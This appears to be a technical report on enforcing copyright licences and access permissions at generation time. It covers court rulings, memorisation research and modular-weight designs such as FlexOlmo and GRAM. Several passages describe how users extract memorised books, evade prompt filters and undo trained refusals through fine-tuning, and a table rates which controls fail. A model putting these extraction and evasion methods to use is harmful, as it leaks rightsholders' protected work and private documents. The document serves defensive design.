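# Enforcing licence and permission scopes when a deployed AI model generates output

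## What a permission scope is and where it can be enforced

A generative AI model produces text, images or sound in answer to a request. Companies train these models on very large collections of existing work, and many also connect them to live sources of documents. Much of that material comes with conditions. A newspaper may allow only short quotations from its archive. An employer may load its contracts into an assistant that all its staff use, but want only its lawyers to read them. A permission scope sets out who may use which material, for what purpose, in what form, where and until when. The rightsholder is the person or body that can grant or refuse the use. Enforcement at generation time means making the system keep to the scope when it answers a request, rather than during training.

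A scope therefore has six dimensions: person, material, purpose, form, territory and term. Rights-management software already represents permissions in roughly this way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a standard language for writing them down. In its *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a policy consists of permitted and prohibited actions on an asset, constraints such as time or place, and duties such as payment. In one of W3C's examples, a user may display a picture only in Germany and only after 2018.

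Suppose a hypothetical assistant that writes text and draws pictures operates under three permissions. A publisher licenses its archive for summaries and for quotations of up to 50 words, to subscribers, until the end of 2027. A studio licenses one cartoon character for personal images that users may not export. A company gives the assistant its contracts, but only its legal department may see their contents. The publisher's permission mostly limits person, form and term, the studio's limits purpose and form, and the company's limits only person. None of the three mentions territory, so a deployer would have to decide what that omission means.

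### Permission to train and permission to output

A rightsholder can let a developer train on a work without letting the finished model reproduce it. A model can also use a work when it generates output without having trained on it. For example, a company's contracts need not be used for training if its assistant can look them up when a lawyer asks.

European law may be moving towards a similar split. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, brought a case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) treated training, the trained model itself, the retrieval of articles and the chatbot's answer as separate questions. An Advocate General's opinion is a proposal that does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, and the judges have yet to rule. Szpunar thought the training questions were hypothetical on the facts, but still gave his view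 that EU law generally allows training under its exception for text and data mining. Rightsholders can opt out of that exception (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI and intellectual property*), although lawyers still argue about what counts as a valid opt-out.

Answers are treated differently. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the Advocate General's opinion, sets out two factors. One is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. The other is whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. In the opinion, the provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not put credible and effective measures in place against it.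 If the Court agrees, a company that trained its model lawfully could still be liable for weak controls on its output.

American courts are less settled on training. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, cite two 2025 rulings that found training language models to be fair use, and a third against Ross, a legal research start-up that had trained on a competitor's editorial notes. An appeals court has since ruled against Ross as well, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), but the judges said theirs was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Claims about outputs are treated separately, and New York judges have let several proceed.

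### How protected material gets into the weights

A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and training sets the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* illustrates this with the *Pride and Prejudice* sentence beginning "There are few people in England". The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program compares the prediction with what Austen wrote and adjusts the weights slightly so that "people" becomes more likely after "there are few". The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples, without filing the text anywhere in the model.

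This first long training run produces the base model. Developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data, and this changes the shared weights for everyone. They can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights (often a type called low-rank, or LoRA), without changing the base model. A service can switch an adapter on for one request and off for the next, but whatever the base model has learned is present for every user.

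Most training examples leave only a diffuse trace in a model, but a few leave much more. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. Memorisation increases with the size of the model and with how often a text recurs in the training data. Extraction means getting memorised material out by querying the model. *Memorization* (2025), a study of whole books in Meta's Llama models, found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity, so a model may hold one novel and barely retain another. A failed extraction attempt does not prove that the material is absent.

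A model can memorise far more of a book than it is likely to output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on overlapping 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, computing the probability that the model would produce each passage exactly when given the 50 tokens before it. The same test was run on a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. A passage counted as memorised if its probability was higher than that of every passage in the newer book, once quotations from older sources had been removed. By that test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% allowing small deviations. The least likely memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Another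 thriller, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no sign of memorisation.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for an extraction claim as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. The publisher's 50-word limit concerns how much the model may quote, so a 45-word quotation would be good evidence that the model had memorised text from the archive but would still be within the licence.

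Courts disagree on whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. A Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion and Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in such cases.) How straightforward extraction is depends on the user and on what stands between them and the weights.

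### One request, seven points of enforcement

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish the model from the system around it, which includes the interface and the input and output filters. Suppose that in March 2027 a subscriber who works in the company's marketing department sends the invented assistant one message. She asks for a summary of the archive's coverage of a dock strike, with a good quotation; the studio's character on the picket line, for the company newsletter; and the penalty clause from a shipping contract.

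The first place to check a permission is her account. Her credential (whatever she presents to prove who she is) shows that she subscribes to the archive and does not work in the legal department. The service also has the date and perhaps a billing country. It cannot tell whether she is the person typing or what she will do with the answer.

The next place a scope can be enforced is the request. The words "for the company newsletter" show that the picture is not for personal use, and no filter could have recovered that fact if she had left them out. W3C's *formal semantics* states that software needs a formal description of the state of the world to evaluate a rule, and that a request may include a purpose as extra information. Somebody has to supply that purpose. In image generation, *AMCR* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most proposed copyright protections work at this stage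 by filtering or rewriting the user's prompt. These filters act before the picture exists, so they cannot check what an innocent-looking description will produce.

The assistant then searches its document collections and adds relevant passages to her request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. At this point the search system can compare each document's label with her department and leave out the contract. Text that never reaches the model cannot leak from it on this request. But checking retrieved documents doesn't restrict what the model's weights already hold, or how much of a permitted article the model quotes.

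At the weights, a deployer can use a gate to control which adapters or larger modules are active. If the studio's character is stored in a separate adapter, the service can leave that adapter off. FlexOlmo, a language model assembled from separately trained modules, applies the same idea to text. Developers can also train the shared model to refuse certain requests. The weights don't contain the subscriber list or today's date, so a trained refusal can depend only on the model's input.

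For each token of the answer, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and a separate sampling step picks one. A filter at this step can count words, compare the growing text with the archive, and stop the quotation at 50 words. It needs a copy of the archive, and it can't detect that the user collected the previous 50 words yesterday unless the service keeps a record. Many image generators start from noise and remove it step by step, so there are no words to count, and Yin and colleagues intervene while the picture is forming.

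Once the answer is complete, a classifier (a separate model that labels content as inside or outside a scope) can examine all of it. At this point the service can catch the character in a picture even if the request never named it. Comparing the picture with the training images would not be enough because, as Arnaudo and colleagues point out, a new picture of a protected character may infringe even if it resembles no training item. But the finished picture does not show whether she wants it for herself or for the newsletter.

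The last enforcement point is the exported file. The service can withhold the download button or, where it allows downloads, add a hidden watermark or signed provenance metadata that records what the file is and what may be done with it. The service cannot prevent screenshots, and its operator learns nothing about what happens to the file after download unless somebody finds a copy and checks it.

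No single enforcement point has all the facts. For example, the 50-word limit for subscribers depends on the user's subscription status, which is known at the account, and on a word count that can be measured only in the output, so the service has to pass the status along to the output check. Purpose is the hardest of the six dimensions to enforce, because at every point the service depends largely on what the user chooses to disclose.

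### Four kinds of user

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a mathematical treatment of copyright protection, models a user as someone who combines outside information with access to a model to produce a work. It helps to add a third factor, the user's effort. An ordinary user asks for what she wants and accepts the reply. A curious user rephrases the request, describes a character without naming it, or asks for the next paragraph. A determined user spends time and money, automates queries, borrows logins and looks for ways to undo the model's training. A fourth kind of user has the model's weights and runs it on his own machines.

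The entries below follow from how each control works. They assume a competent build, and a careless one does worse.

| Point of enforcement | Ordinary | Curious | Determined | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Holds | Holds | Holds unless someone shares a login | Gone |
| Request filter | Holds | Leaks | Fails | Gone |
| Retrieved documents | Holds | Holds | Holds if the check comes before the model | Holds for documents kept on the server |
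| Weights: material left out | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Weights: trained refusal | Mostly holds | Leaks | Fails | Fails |
| Token selection | Holds | Holds | Stops exact copies only | Gone |
| Finished output | Holds | Mostly holds | Misses disguised content | Gone |
| Exported file | Marks usually stay | Screenshot may lose them | Marks come off | Marks never added |

Output controls need to cover ordinary users too, partly for their own protection. A model can produce a near-exact copy of material in its training data whatever the user intended, which Cooper and Grimmelmann call regurgitation, and an ordinary user may then publish the copy without knowing it is one.

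The evidence on determined users needs more care. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how they can extract books from commercial services, where they have far less control than over a downloaded model. They can also use fine-tuning. Cooper recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. But Cooper rejects the headline result of a much-cited 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure pools matches as short as five words from 100 attempts per excerpt, and the prompts were detailed summaries of the passages sought. The paper also did not test books the models had never seen. Cooper estimates that the queries for one of the three models cost about $11,500 across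 81 books, or about $140 a book, for fragments that only a reader with the original could put in order. The longest unbroken passage, at around 460 words, was still real extraction and more than nine times the publisher's limit.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that users of Llama 3.1 405B had to open an account and accept a licence, but these steps do not control what they run afterwards. Researchers extracted an entire 300-page *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short prompt. The holder also chooses how the model selects its tokens. Cooper and colleagues mention a decoding method that recovers improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 samples, so the 100,000-attempt budget is not a safe upper limit. If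 the invented assistant's weights leaked, the publisher would lose control of whatever part of its archive the base model had memorised, and the studio would lose control of its character if the leaked files included the adapter. The company's contracts would stay private, provided that nobody had ever trained on them and the documents themselves had not leaked.

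## Turning a licence into rules a system can check

Lawyers write licences for other people to interpret, whereas a program needs conditions that come out true or false. Before the invented assistant can enforce anything, somebody has to translate. The publisher's quotation clause might become this rule:

```
allow quotation = (user subscribes)
              AND (date is before 1 January 2028)
              AND (words quoted from the archive ≤ 50)
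```

To write even this much, the programmer had to guess what the publisher meant. Do the 50 words apply to each quotation, each article or each answer? If they apply to each quotation, a subscriber could collect a 500-word article in ten messages. Does a translated sentence count as a quotation? What should happen when a user reopens an old conversation in January 2028 and finds a 2027 quotation still in it? Software can enforce any of these readings, so it is best for the parties to choose one before they sign.

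### The three licences, clause by clause

Suppose the studio's licence also forbids pictures "in the style of" its other films. The three licences then contain nine clauses.

| Clause | What decides it | What the parties still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher: subscribers only | Account | Whether a company's subscription covers all its staff |
| Publisher: until the end of 2027 | The service's clock | Time zone, and quotations in saved conversations |
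| Publisher: quotations up to 50 words | Output, compared with the archive | Whether the limit is per quotation, article or answer |
| Publisher: summaries | Output, in part | How detailed a summary may be |
| Studio: one character | Output, with some errors | How close a lookalike may come |
| Studio: personal images only | Not decidable at generation time | What counts as personal |
| Studio: no export | Nothing to decide, since the service offers no download | Whether sharing inside the service is export |
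| Studio: nothing "in the style of" its other films | Not decidable at generation time | What a style is |
| Company: legal department only | Account, plus a label on each document | Outside lawyers, and staff who change jobs |

The company's clause is the easiest to turn into a rule, provided that the deployer applies it to the documents rather than to the answers. An assistant that had read the contracts could tell the marketing department that the average late-delivery penalty is 4% without quoting them, and an output filter looking for contract language would let that answer through.

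Clauses such as "personal" or "non-commercial" depend on the user's purpose, which she may not know when she makes the request. She might ask for the character holding a balloon, print it on her son's birthday card, and a month later print the same picture on T-shirts for sale. The account, the request and the picture are the same both times, and the commercial use starts after the service has delivered the picture. A deployer can replace the clause with conditions it can check, such as a consumer account, a low resolution and a declaration by the user. Each of these substitutes gets some cases wrong. For example, requiring a consumer account would let through a freelance illustrator who has one and block a teacher who uses the school's business account to decorate her own calendar. The studio ought to approve the substitutes when it signs, because they are what the system will enforce.

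"In the style of" fails for a different reason. The service can inspect the whole picture, but there is no agreed test of when two pictures share a style. A classifier trained on the studio's films would return a score, say 0.7, and the parties would have to agree how high a score is too high. The system would then be enforcing that threshold instead of the clause. A cruder substitute is to refuse any request that names the studio, its films or its directors. This is easy to check, but users can get round it about as easily by describing the look instead.

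Rightsholders can avoid some of this trouble by licensing a narrower act, as in OpenAI's June 2026 display agreement with Getty Images. Displaying an existing photograph is far easier to control than generating a new one, because a service can look up the conditions for a file it fetches from a catalogue.

### What courts have required of outputs

A deployer also needs rules for material it has no licence to use, and those rules come from the law. Three European cases bear on what a deployer must do about its model's outputs.

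GEMA, which collects licence fees for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich. According to the law firm CMS, GEMA complained that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025. It found that both the copies inside the models and the answers infringed copyright, and held OpenAI rather than its users responsible for the answers. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter that blocks copied lyrics could satisfy the order about reproduction, but the lyrics would still be in the model's weights.

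The court did not prescribe a technique. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the judges accepted that removing data from a trained model is hard, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm expects this to require several layers of measures, including output filters and retraining. The ruling concerns only nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. According to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

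In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided the same month, Getty dropped its claim that some of Stable Diffusion's pictures infringed copyright because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. This gave Getty what it could have won from the court on that claim. Getty also dropped its claim over the model's training during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The judge rejected the remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing copy, and in December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty did win a narrow trade mark point because earlier versions of the model had generated pictures with imitations of its watermarks, so a deployer may need to check pictures for trade marks as well as copied content.

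Of the three, the Like Company case against Google comes closest to specifying an output check. Advocate General Szpunar says that retrieving articles for a chatbot's answers is an online use of a press publication, while training is not. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, a chatbot provider generally infringes the separate right of making articles available to the public when their wording is systematically recognisable in the answers.

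Szpunar's two factors, unlawful access and reuse of recognisable wording, translate partly into code. A retrieval log can show whether the system bypassed a paywall, and the service can compare its answer with the article it fetched. It cannot directly measure whether a reader still needs the original, so it would have to use proxies such as the share of the article that the answer repeats. To judge whether reuse happens "systematically", the operator would have to sample many answers and measure how often recognisable wording appears. It would also have to look for text that came from the model's weights. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a statistical system cannot completely rule out memorised text, but said there was no evidence that it had happened with these articles.

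### Signals that machines can read

Most publishers will never negotiate a contract with most AI companies, but they can still state their terms in a form that software can read. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) divides these terms into those attached to a website and those attached to each file.

The oldest website signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists which crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) may visit each part of the site. AI training crawlers identify themselves by name, so an owner can block them while allowing search engines. A file can also carry a signal in its metadata. The photo standard of IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, has a field for refusing data mining. The field has no setting for granting permission, and leaving it blank doesn't grant any. Files with signed provenance metadata in the C2PA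 format can separately allow or refuse use in training a model and use in running one.

All of these amount to little more than a yes or a no, whereas Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is closer to a real licence. The *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025), whose editors include staff of Condé Nast and Yahoo, defines a file that lists permitted and prohibited uses, classes of user, countries and prices. It treats training on a work (`ai-train`) and feeding it to a model to produce an answer (`ai-input`) as separate uses. Publishers can charge per crawl, per training run or per answer to which a work contributes.

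The assistant's publisher could express part of its licence this way by permitting `ai-input` and prohibiting `ai-train`. RSL has no standard term for the subscriber restriction or the 50-word cap, so the publisher would have to link to its own page for those. To apply the end date, the publisher could change the file on 1 January 2028, but a system that follows the standard need only recheck every 30 days unless the publisher has set a shorter interval.

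RSL's terms for users are easy to misread. `personal` and `non-commercial` look like what the studio wants, but the committee applies them to whoever operates the AI system, and not to the people who receive its output. A studio that chose `personal` would probably shut out every commercial chatbot instead of restricting the chatbot's users. (Elsewhere the same specification calls them classes of "end users", which doesn't help.)

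Few publishers have adopted RSL through robots.txt so far. IPTC's *RSL — License*, a survey of 502 publisher robots.txt files, lists two that point to an RSL licence, those of *Bild* and *The Guardian*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a simpler vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines just two uses, training an AI model and search. A publisher can allow or disallow each use, and if it does neither, its preference is unknown. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page had given August 2026 as the target for the finished standard, but the draft dated 19 August 2026 carries a warning that the working group has not reached consensus on it.

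Neither use covers a chatbot that retrieves an article and summarises it, which is what Like Company is suing over. Keller and Thomson's definition of search excludes summaries. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an argument over adding a category for this. Supporters cited data showing that crawling for AI answers is replacing search traffic and reducing visits to small publishers. One participant objected that controlling what people do with information after publication goes against the basic bargain of the open web. Another noted that users can paste a link into the chatbot themselves, which bypasses the site's instructions to crawlers. Members volunteered to draft the category, but four months later the draft still lacked it. IPTC warns that without an agreed standard, RSL or Cloudflare's Content Signals may become the standard by default.

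Even a finished vocabulary would only express preferences. Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism" and leave recipients to decide whether to follow them. They also expect a private contract to override a general signal, so a deployer that holds a licence should check the licence first.

### When a work leaves its website

Suppose a fan copies a drawing of a character from the studio's website and posts it on a social network. The studio's robots.txt file stays on its own server, so a crawler that finds the copy reads only the social network's instructions. Balan and colleagues name this as the main weakness of site-level signals. Metadata inside the image file would travel with the copy, but many social platforms strip metadata from uploads.

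Their proposal, Content ARCs (short for authenticity, rights and compensation), rebuilds the link from the picture itself. In the authenticity phase, the studio signs a record of where the drawing came from and stores a copy of the record in a registry. The registry files it under an identifier that survives copying, either a watermark hidden in the picture or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from how the picture looks. A developer who finds the fan's copy can compute its fingerprint and look up the record.

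The record leads to the rights phase, where a licence sets out the terms in ODRL, W3C's language for permissions. Because the licence is stored separately, the studio can amend or revoke it after thousands of copies of the file have spread. In the compensation phase, software pays the studio when somebody uses the licence.

Balan and colleagues designed this for clearing training data, and the payment step is harder for generated output. If an assistant retrieves an article to answer a question, it's clear which article to pay for. If the answer comes only from the model's weights, somebody has to estimate which training items contributed. Current methods either measure resemblance, which doesn't show that an item influenced the answer, or trace influence directly but don't scale to billions of items.

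Content ARCs finds that none of the existing systems it compares covers all three phases. Its own framework deliberately relies on contracts and courts to make people comply, rather than using the licence to block unlicensed use. A deployer that adopted it would therefore still have to build the checks that run when its model answers.

### Whose work is it?

Matching a picture to a work by its fingerprint is not fully reliable, because different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Balan and colleagues criticise the image method in the international standard ISO 24138, which gives each picture a 64-bit code. If the codes were random, the chance that at least two of n pictures share a code would be about 1 − exp(−n²/2⁶⁵), which reaches 50% at around 5 billion pictures.

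That figure is for a clash anywhere in the collection, and a single exact lookup would rarely hit one. But exact lookups are of little use, because resizing a picture can change some of the bits in its code. If the system accepts any code that differs by up to eight bits, about 5.1 billion of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible codes count as a match for each picture. In a registry of 5 billion pictures, an average lookup would then return about 1.4 false matches. Newer fingerprints computed by neural networks perform better, but most are proprietary and difficult to standardise. None of these methods solves the studio's problem with new drawings of its character, which are not copies of any registered picture.

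Once the system has found the work, it must identify the owner, but a signal seldom proves ownership. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from that server. A publisher's archive may well contain agency photographs and guest essays that the publisher has no right to license to an AI company. RSL lets a publisher warrant that it owns the work and link to proof, but both steps are optional. Many of the decentralised licensing systems identify a rightsholder by a blockchain wallet address, which proves that someone controls the wallet but not that they created the work.

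Shared ownership makes this even harder. A song may have a composer, a lyricist and a publisher for each. In the United States, one joint owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as they get their share of the money. In Britain, all the owners must agree. To decide whether permission from one of two co-writers is enough, a deployer would therefore need to know the user's country as well as the owners' names.

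When signals conflict, Keller and Thomson apply the most restrictive one, and in RSL a prohibition overrides a permission. This is the cautious choice, and it fits British co-ownership law better than American. But it also lets anyone who can attach a refusal to a work block its use, even if they have no claim to the work. A deployer could limit the damage by honouring a disputed refusal for a fixed period while it asks for evidence.

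### What happens when nobody has answered

Most works carry no signal of what their rightsholders permit, so the default rule often matters more than the vocabulary for expressing permissions. Opt-in rules forbid use unless the rightsholder has agreed, while opt-out rules allow it unless the rightsholder has objected. In the dispute over training, as Balan and colleagues summarise it, rightsholders say that only opt-in gives them real control over their work and fair payment, and developers reply that they cannot seek permission for billions of items. The EU's text and data mining exception is an opt-out rule. Keller and Thomson take no position on how to treat an unknown preference. OpenAI moved from opt-out towards opt-in for characters in its video app Sora 2 within days of launching it.

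The developers' argument from scale is weaker at generation time, at least for licensed material. The invented assistant has only three licences to apply, and it could reasonably refuse every use they don't mention. The argument still holds for whatever else its base model memorised, because that material could come from billions of items and a deployer cannot wait for permission for each one. For that material, a general filter against long verbatim copying is a more practical default, with stricter rules for works whose owners have come forward.

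The rules for the three licences also need defaults, because the system may not know whether a condition is met. If any condition is false, the service refuses. If none is false but one is unknown, the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When the system cannot confirm that someone works in the legal department, it should withhold the contract, because disclosing a penalty clause can't be undone. When a user hasn't said what a picture is for, the service can ask her, or it can draw the picture and keep it inside the app.

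The publisher's silence about territory is harder to interpret. RSL restricts use by country only if the publisher lists countries, which suggests that a licence without a list applies worldwide. But the committee also requires implementers to read licences conservatively, to avoid widening anyone's rights by accident. Until the publisher answers, the deployer could offer the archive only in countries where the publisher already sells subscriptions.

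## Keeping licensed knowledge in separate weights

Leaving licensed material out of the weights is the only control in the first section's table that works against every kind of user, including someone running the model on their own machines. Done literally, this takes a separate model for each combination of permissions, so four licensed sources would require 16 large models, which no deployer is going to train. A more practical approach is to train the shared weights on unrestricted material, train a small extra set of weights on each licensed source, and load each extra set only for people entitled to it. If the separation works, everyone else gets a model that has learned nothing from that source, so prompts cannot extract its content.

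### Two ways to switch weights off

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each layer the model takes a list of numbers x, which represents the text it is processing, and multiplies it by a matrix W. A low-rank adapter adds a second, much smaller product to the result:

```
output = Wx + BAx
```

The matrix A reduces x to a few numbers, often eight, and B expands them again. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536 at that size of eight, or 0.4% as many. The developer freezes W and trains only A and B. To switch the adapter off, the server skips the term BAx, and the output is then exactly Wx, with no trace of the adapter's training. Some operators add BA into W to save computing time, but then the server can no longer switch the adapter off this way.

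A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel blocks, called experts, in each layer. A router scores them for every token, and the layer combines the best few:

```
y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x)     (summed over the k highest-scoring experts)
```

Here r(x) is the list of scores, softmax turns the scores into positive shares, and Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. To switch an expert off, the operator removes it from the list before the router picks its top k. Another expert then takes its place and the other experts' shares change, so the result depends on how the operator handles the shares.

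Switching off experts can badly damage a model if the remaining experts are weighted wrongly. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that switched off half the experts in each expert layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity rose from 9 to 17 when the remaining experts kept their original output weights, and to 258,622 when the researchers scaled those weights up to add to one. DeepSeek had trained the model with weights that add up to less than one, so the scaled-up expert output overwhelmed the rest of the layer. Qwen3 and Granite, whose developers had trained them with weights that do add to one, suffered most when the weights were left unscaled. The safe course is to weight the remaining experts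 by the rule used in training.

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model doesn't give a rightsholder a usable way to withdraw their material, because its developer trains all the experts together on all the data. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports the effect of removing seven of the eight active experts at single layers of OLMoE, an open model. In the early and middle layers tested, average prediction loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, a small amount. If a layer still works after losing most of its active experts, deleting one is a poor way to withdraw a newspaper archive. To make a source removable, the developer has to decide before training which weights that source may change.

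### FlexOlmo: modules trained by the data's owners

The Allen Institute for AI and several universities designed FlexOlmo to keep licensed knowledge in separate weights (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FLEXOLMO*). They first trained a public model of 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text, after removing news and creative writing. They then froze the model and gave every data owner a copy.

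Each owner duplicates the feedforward blocks in the public model's layers to get a model with two experts. The owner trains the copy on its own data and keeps the original and the shared layers frozen. Because every owner's module learns to work alongside the same public expert, modules from owners who have never dealt with each other can later work together. When Shi and colleagues left out this step in a smaller trial, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

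The owner also produces a router embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the kind of text its module suits. It starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it. To assemble the final model, the developer stacks these lists as the rows of the router's matrix, one row for each module and one for the public expert. No further training is necessary, although lightly tuning the router on public text improves the results. Each module competed only with the public expert during training, so the developer lowers every module's score by a constant to compensate. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's row and module.

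The owner keeps the documents on its premises but shares the router embedding. According to *MetaMoE* (2026), anyone who receives the embedding learns the average of the private data, although later tuning makes that average less exact. This might matter for a hospital, though it hardly matters for a newspaper.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners with collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. The merged model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for each token. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. The simple average score in the full test rose by less, from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%, and about half of that rise came from maths and code, where the public model had performed very poorly. More important for a rightsholder, keeping the sources apart lowered performance only slightly.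 In a trial with four sources, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, against 46.3 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, and 51.5 for one trained with twice as much computation.

In an opt-out test, deleting the news module made news writing worse and barely changed results on unrelated tasks, so the module can be switched off. This is weaker evidence that a publisher can withdraw an archive. The public model, which had trained on no document labelled as news, already scored 76.0 on the news-writing test, compared with 80.7 for the full model. The test also measured how well a model writes a news story, but a publisher wants to know whether the system can still reproduce its articles.

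An extraction test comes closer to that. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and had it generate the next 256 tokens ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. The public model scored 0.1% without having seen any of the maths data, because some openings allow only one sensible continuation. The maths expert alone scored 1.6%, and the combined model with that expert switched on scored 0.7%. These rates are probably near the top of the range for FlexOlmo's modules, since the maths set was the smallest and its owner trained on it three times instead of once. But the test made only ten attempts per document, and a determined user can make thousands.

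Shi and colleagues did not test the combined model with the maths module deleted, which is the case a departing rightsholder would care about most. That model should, by design, score about the same as the public model. While the module is on, 0.7% is 70 documents in 10,000, so entitled users can still receive copied text. For private data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single document changes the weights much.

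### What happens in later training

FlexOlmo's owners train on plain text, but a commercial assistant needs further training to follow instructions and use tools, and the separation is harder to maintain at that stage. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added separately trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a finished 7-billion-weight chat model. Their method, BAR, scored 49.1 on average, compared with 47.8 for a single model retrained on all the new data, or 50.5 when that retraining included an extra stage of bulk reading. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and moved no other category by more than two points. This suggests that a publisher could deliver a new module every year without disrupting anyone else's.

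BAR gets its results partly by changing the shared layers, which is a problem when an owner withdraws. With those layers frozen, as in FlexOlmo, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised the score to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, BAR unfreezes all the shared layers, then averages the owners' versions of them when it merges the experts. By then an owner's data has changed weights that every user relies on, and deleting the owner's expert does not change them back. Morrison and colleagues designed BAR for upgrades, not withdrawals. A deployer that wants both could use licensed text only in the first stage, when BAR keeps the shared layers frozen, and do the instruction training on its own material.

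### GRAM: one training run with labelled modules

FlexOlmo and BAR both add modules to a model that already exists. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) build the separation into the first training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it mainly to restrict dangerous abilities, but the method works on any data that carries a label. Each layer has a large core block, E₁, and one small module for each restricted domain:

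```
output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)
```

Each m is 1 or 0. The core's is always 1, and the operator sets the others, so there is no router.

The training rule depends on each batch's label. For a batch from a restricted domain, such as virology, the core and the virology module both run. The training program always updates the module but updates the core on only some of these batches (half in the main experiment). For a batch of general text, it updates the core, and one time in five it also switches on and updates a random module. This keeps the core working well whether the modules are on or off.

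Roland and colleagues measure the separation with a compute ratio. They take the number of steps an ordinary model, trained on everything, needs to match the tested model's loss, and divide it by the number of steps in the ordinary model's full training. For example, if a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000 of 100,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for material the user may have and 0 for the rest. No model gets near 0, because a model can predict much of any text from general English alone. The realistic target is the score of a model trained without the restricted data. On a collection of children's stories sorted by topic, models filtered this way scored 0.78 on the missing topics and GRAM scored 0.77.

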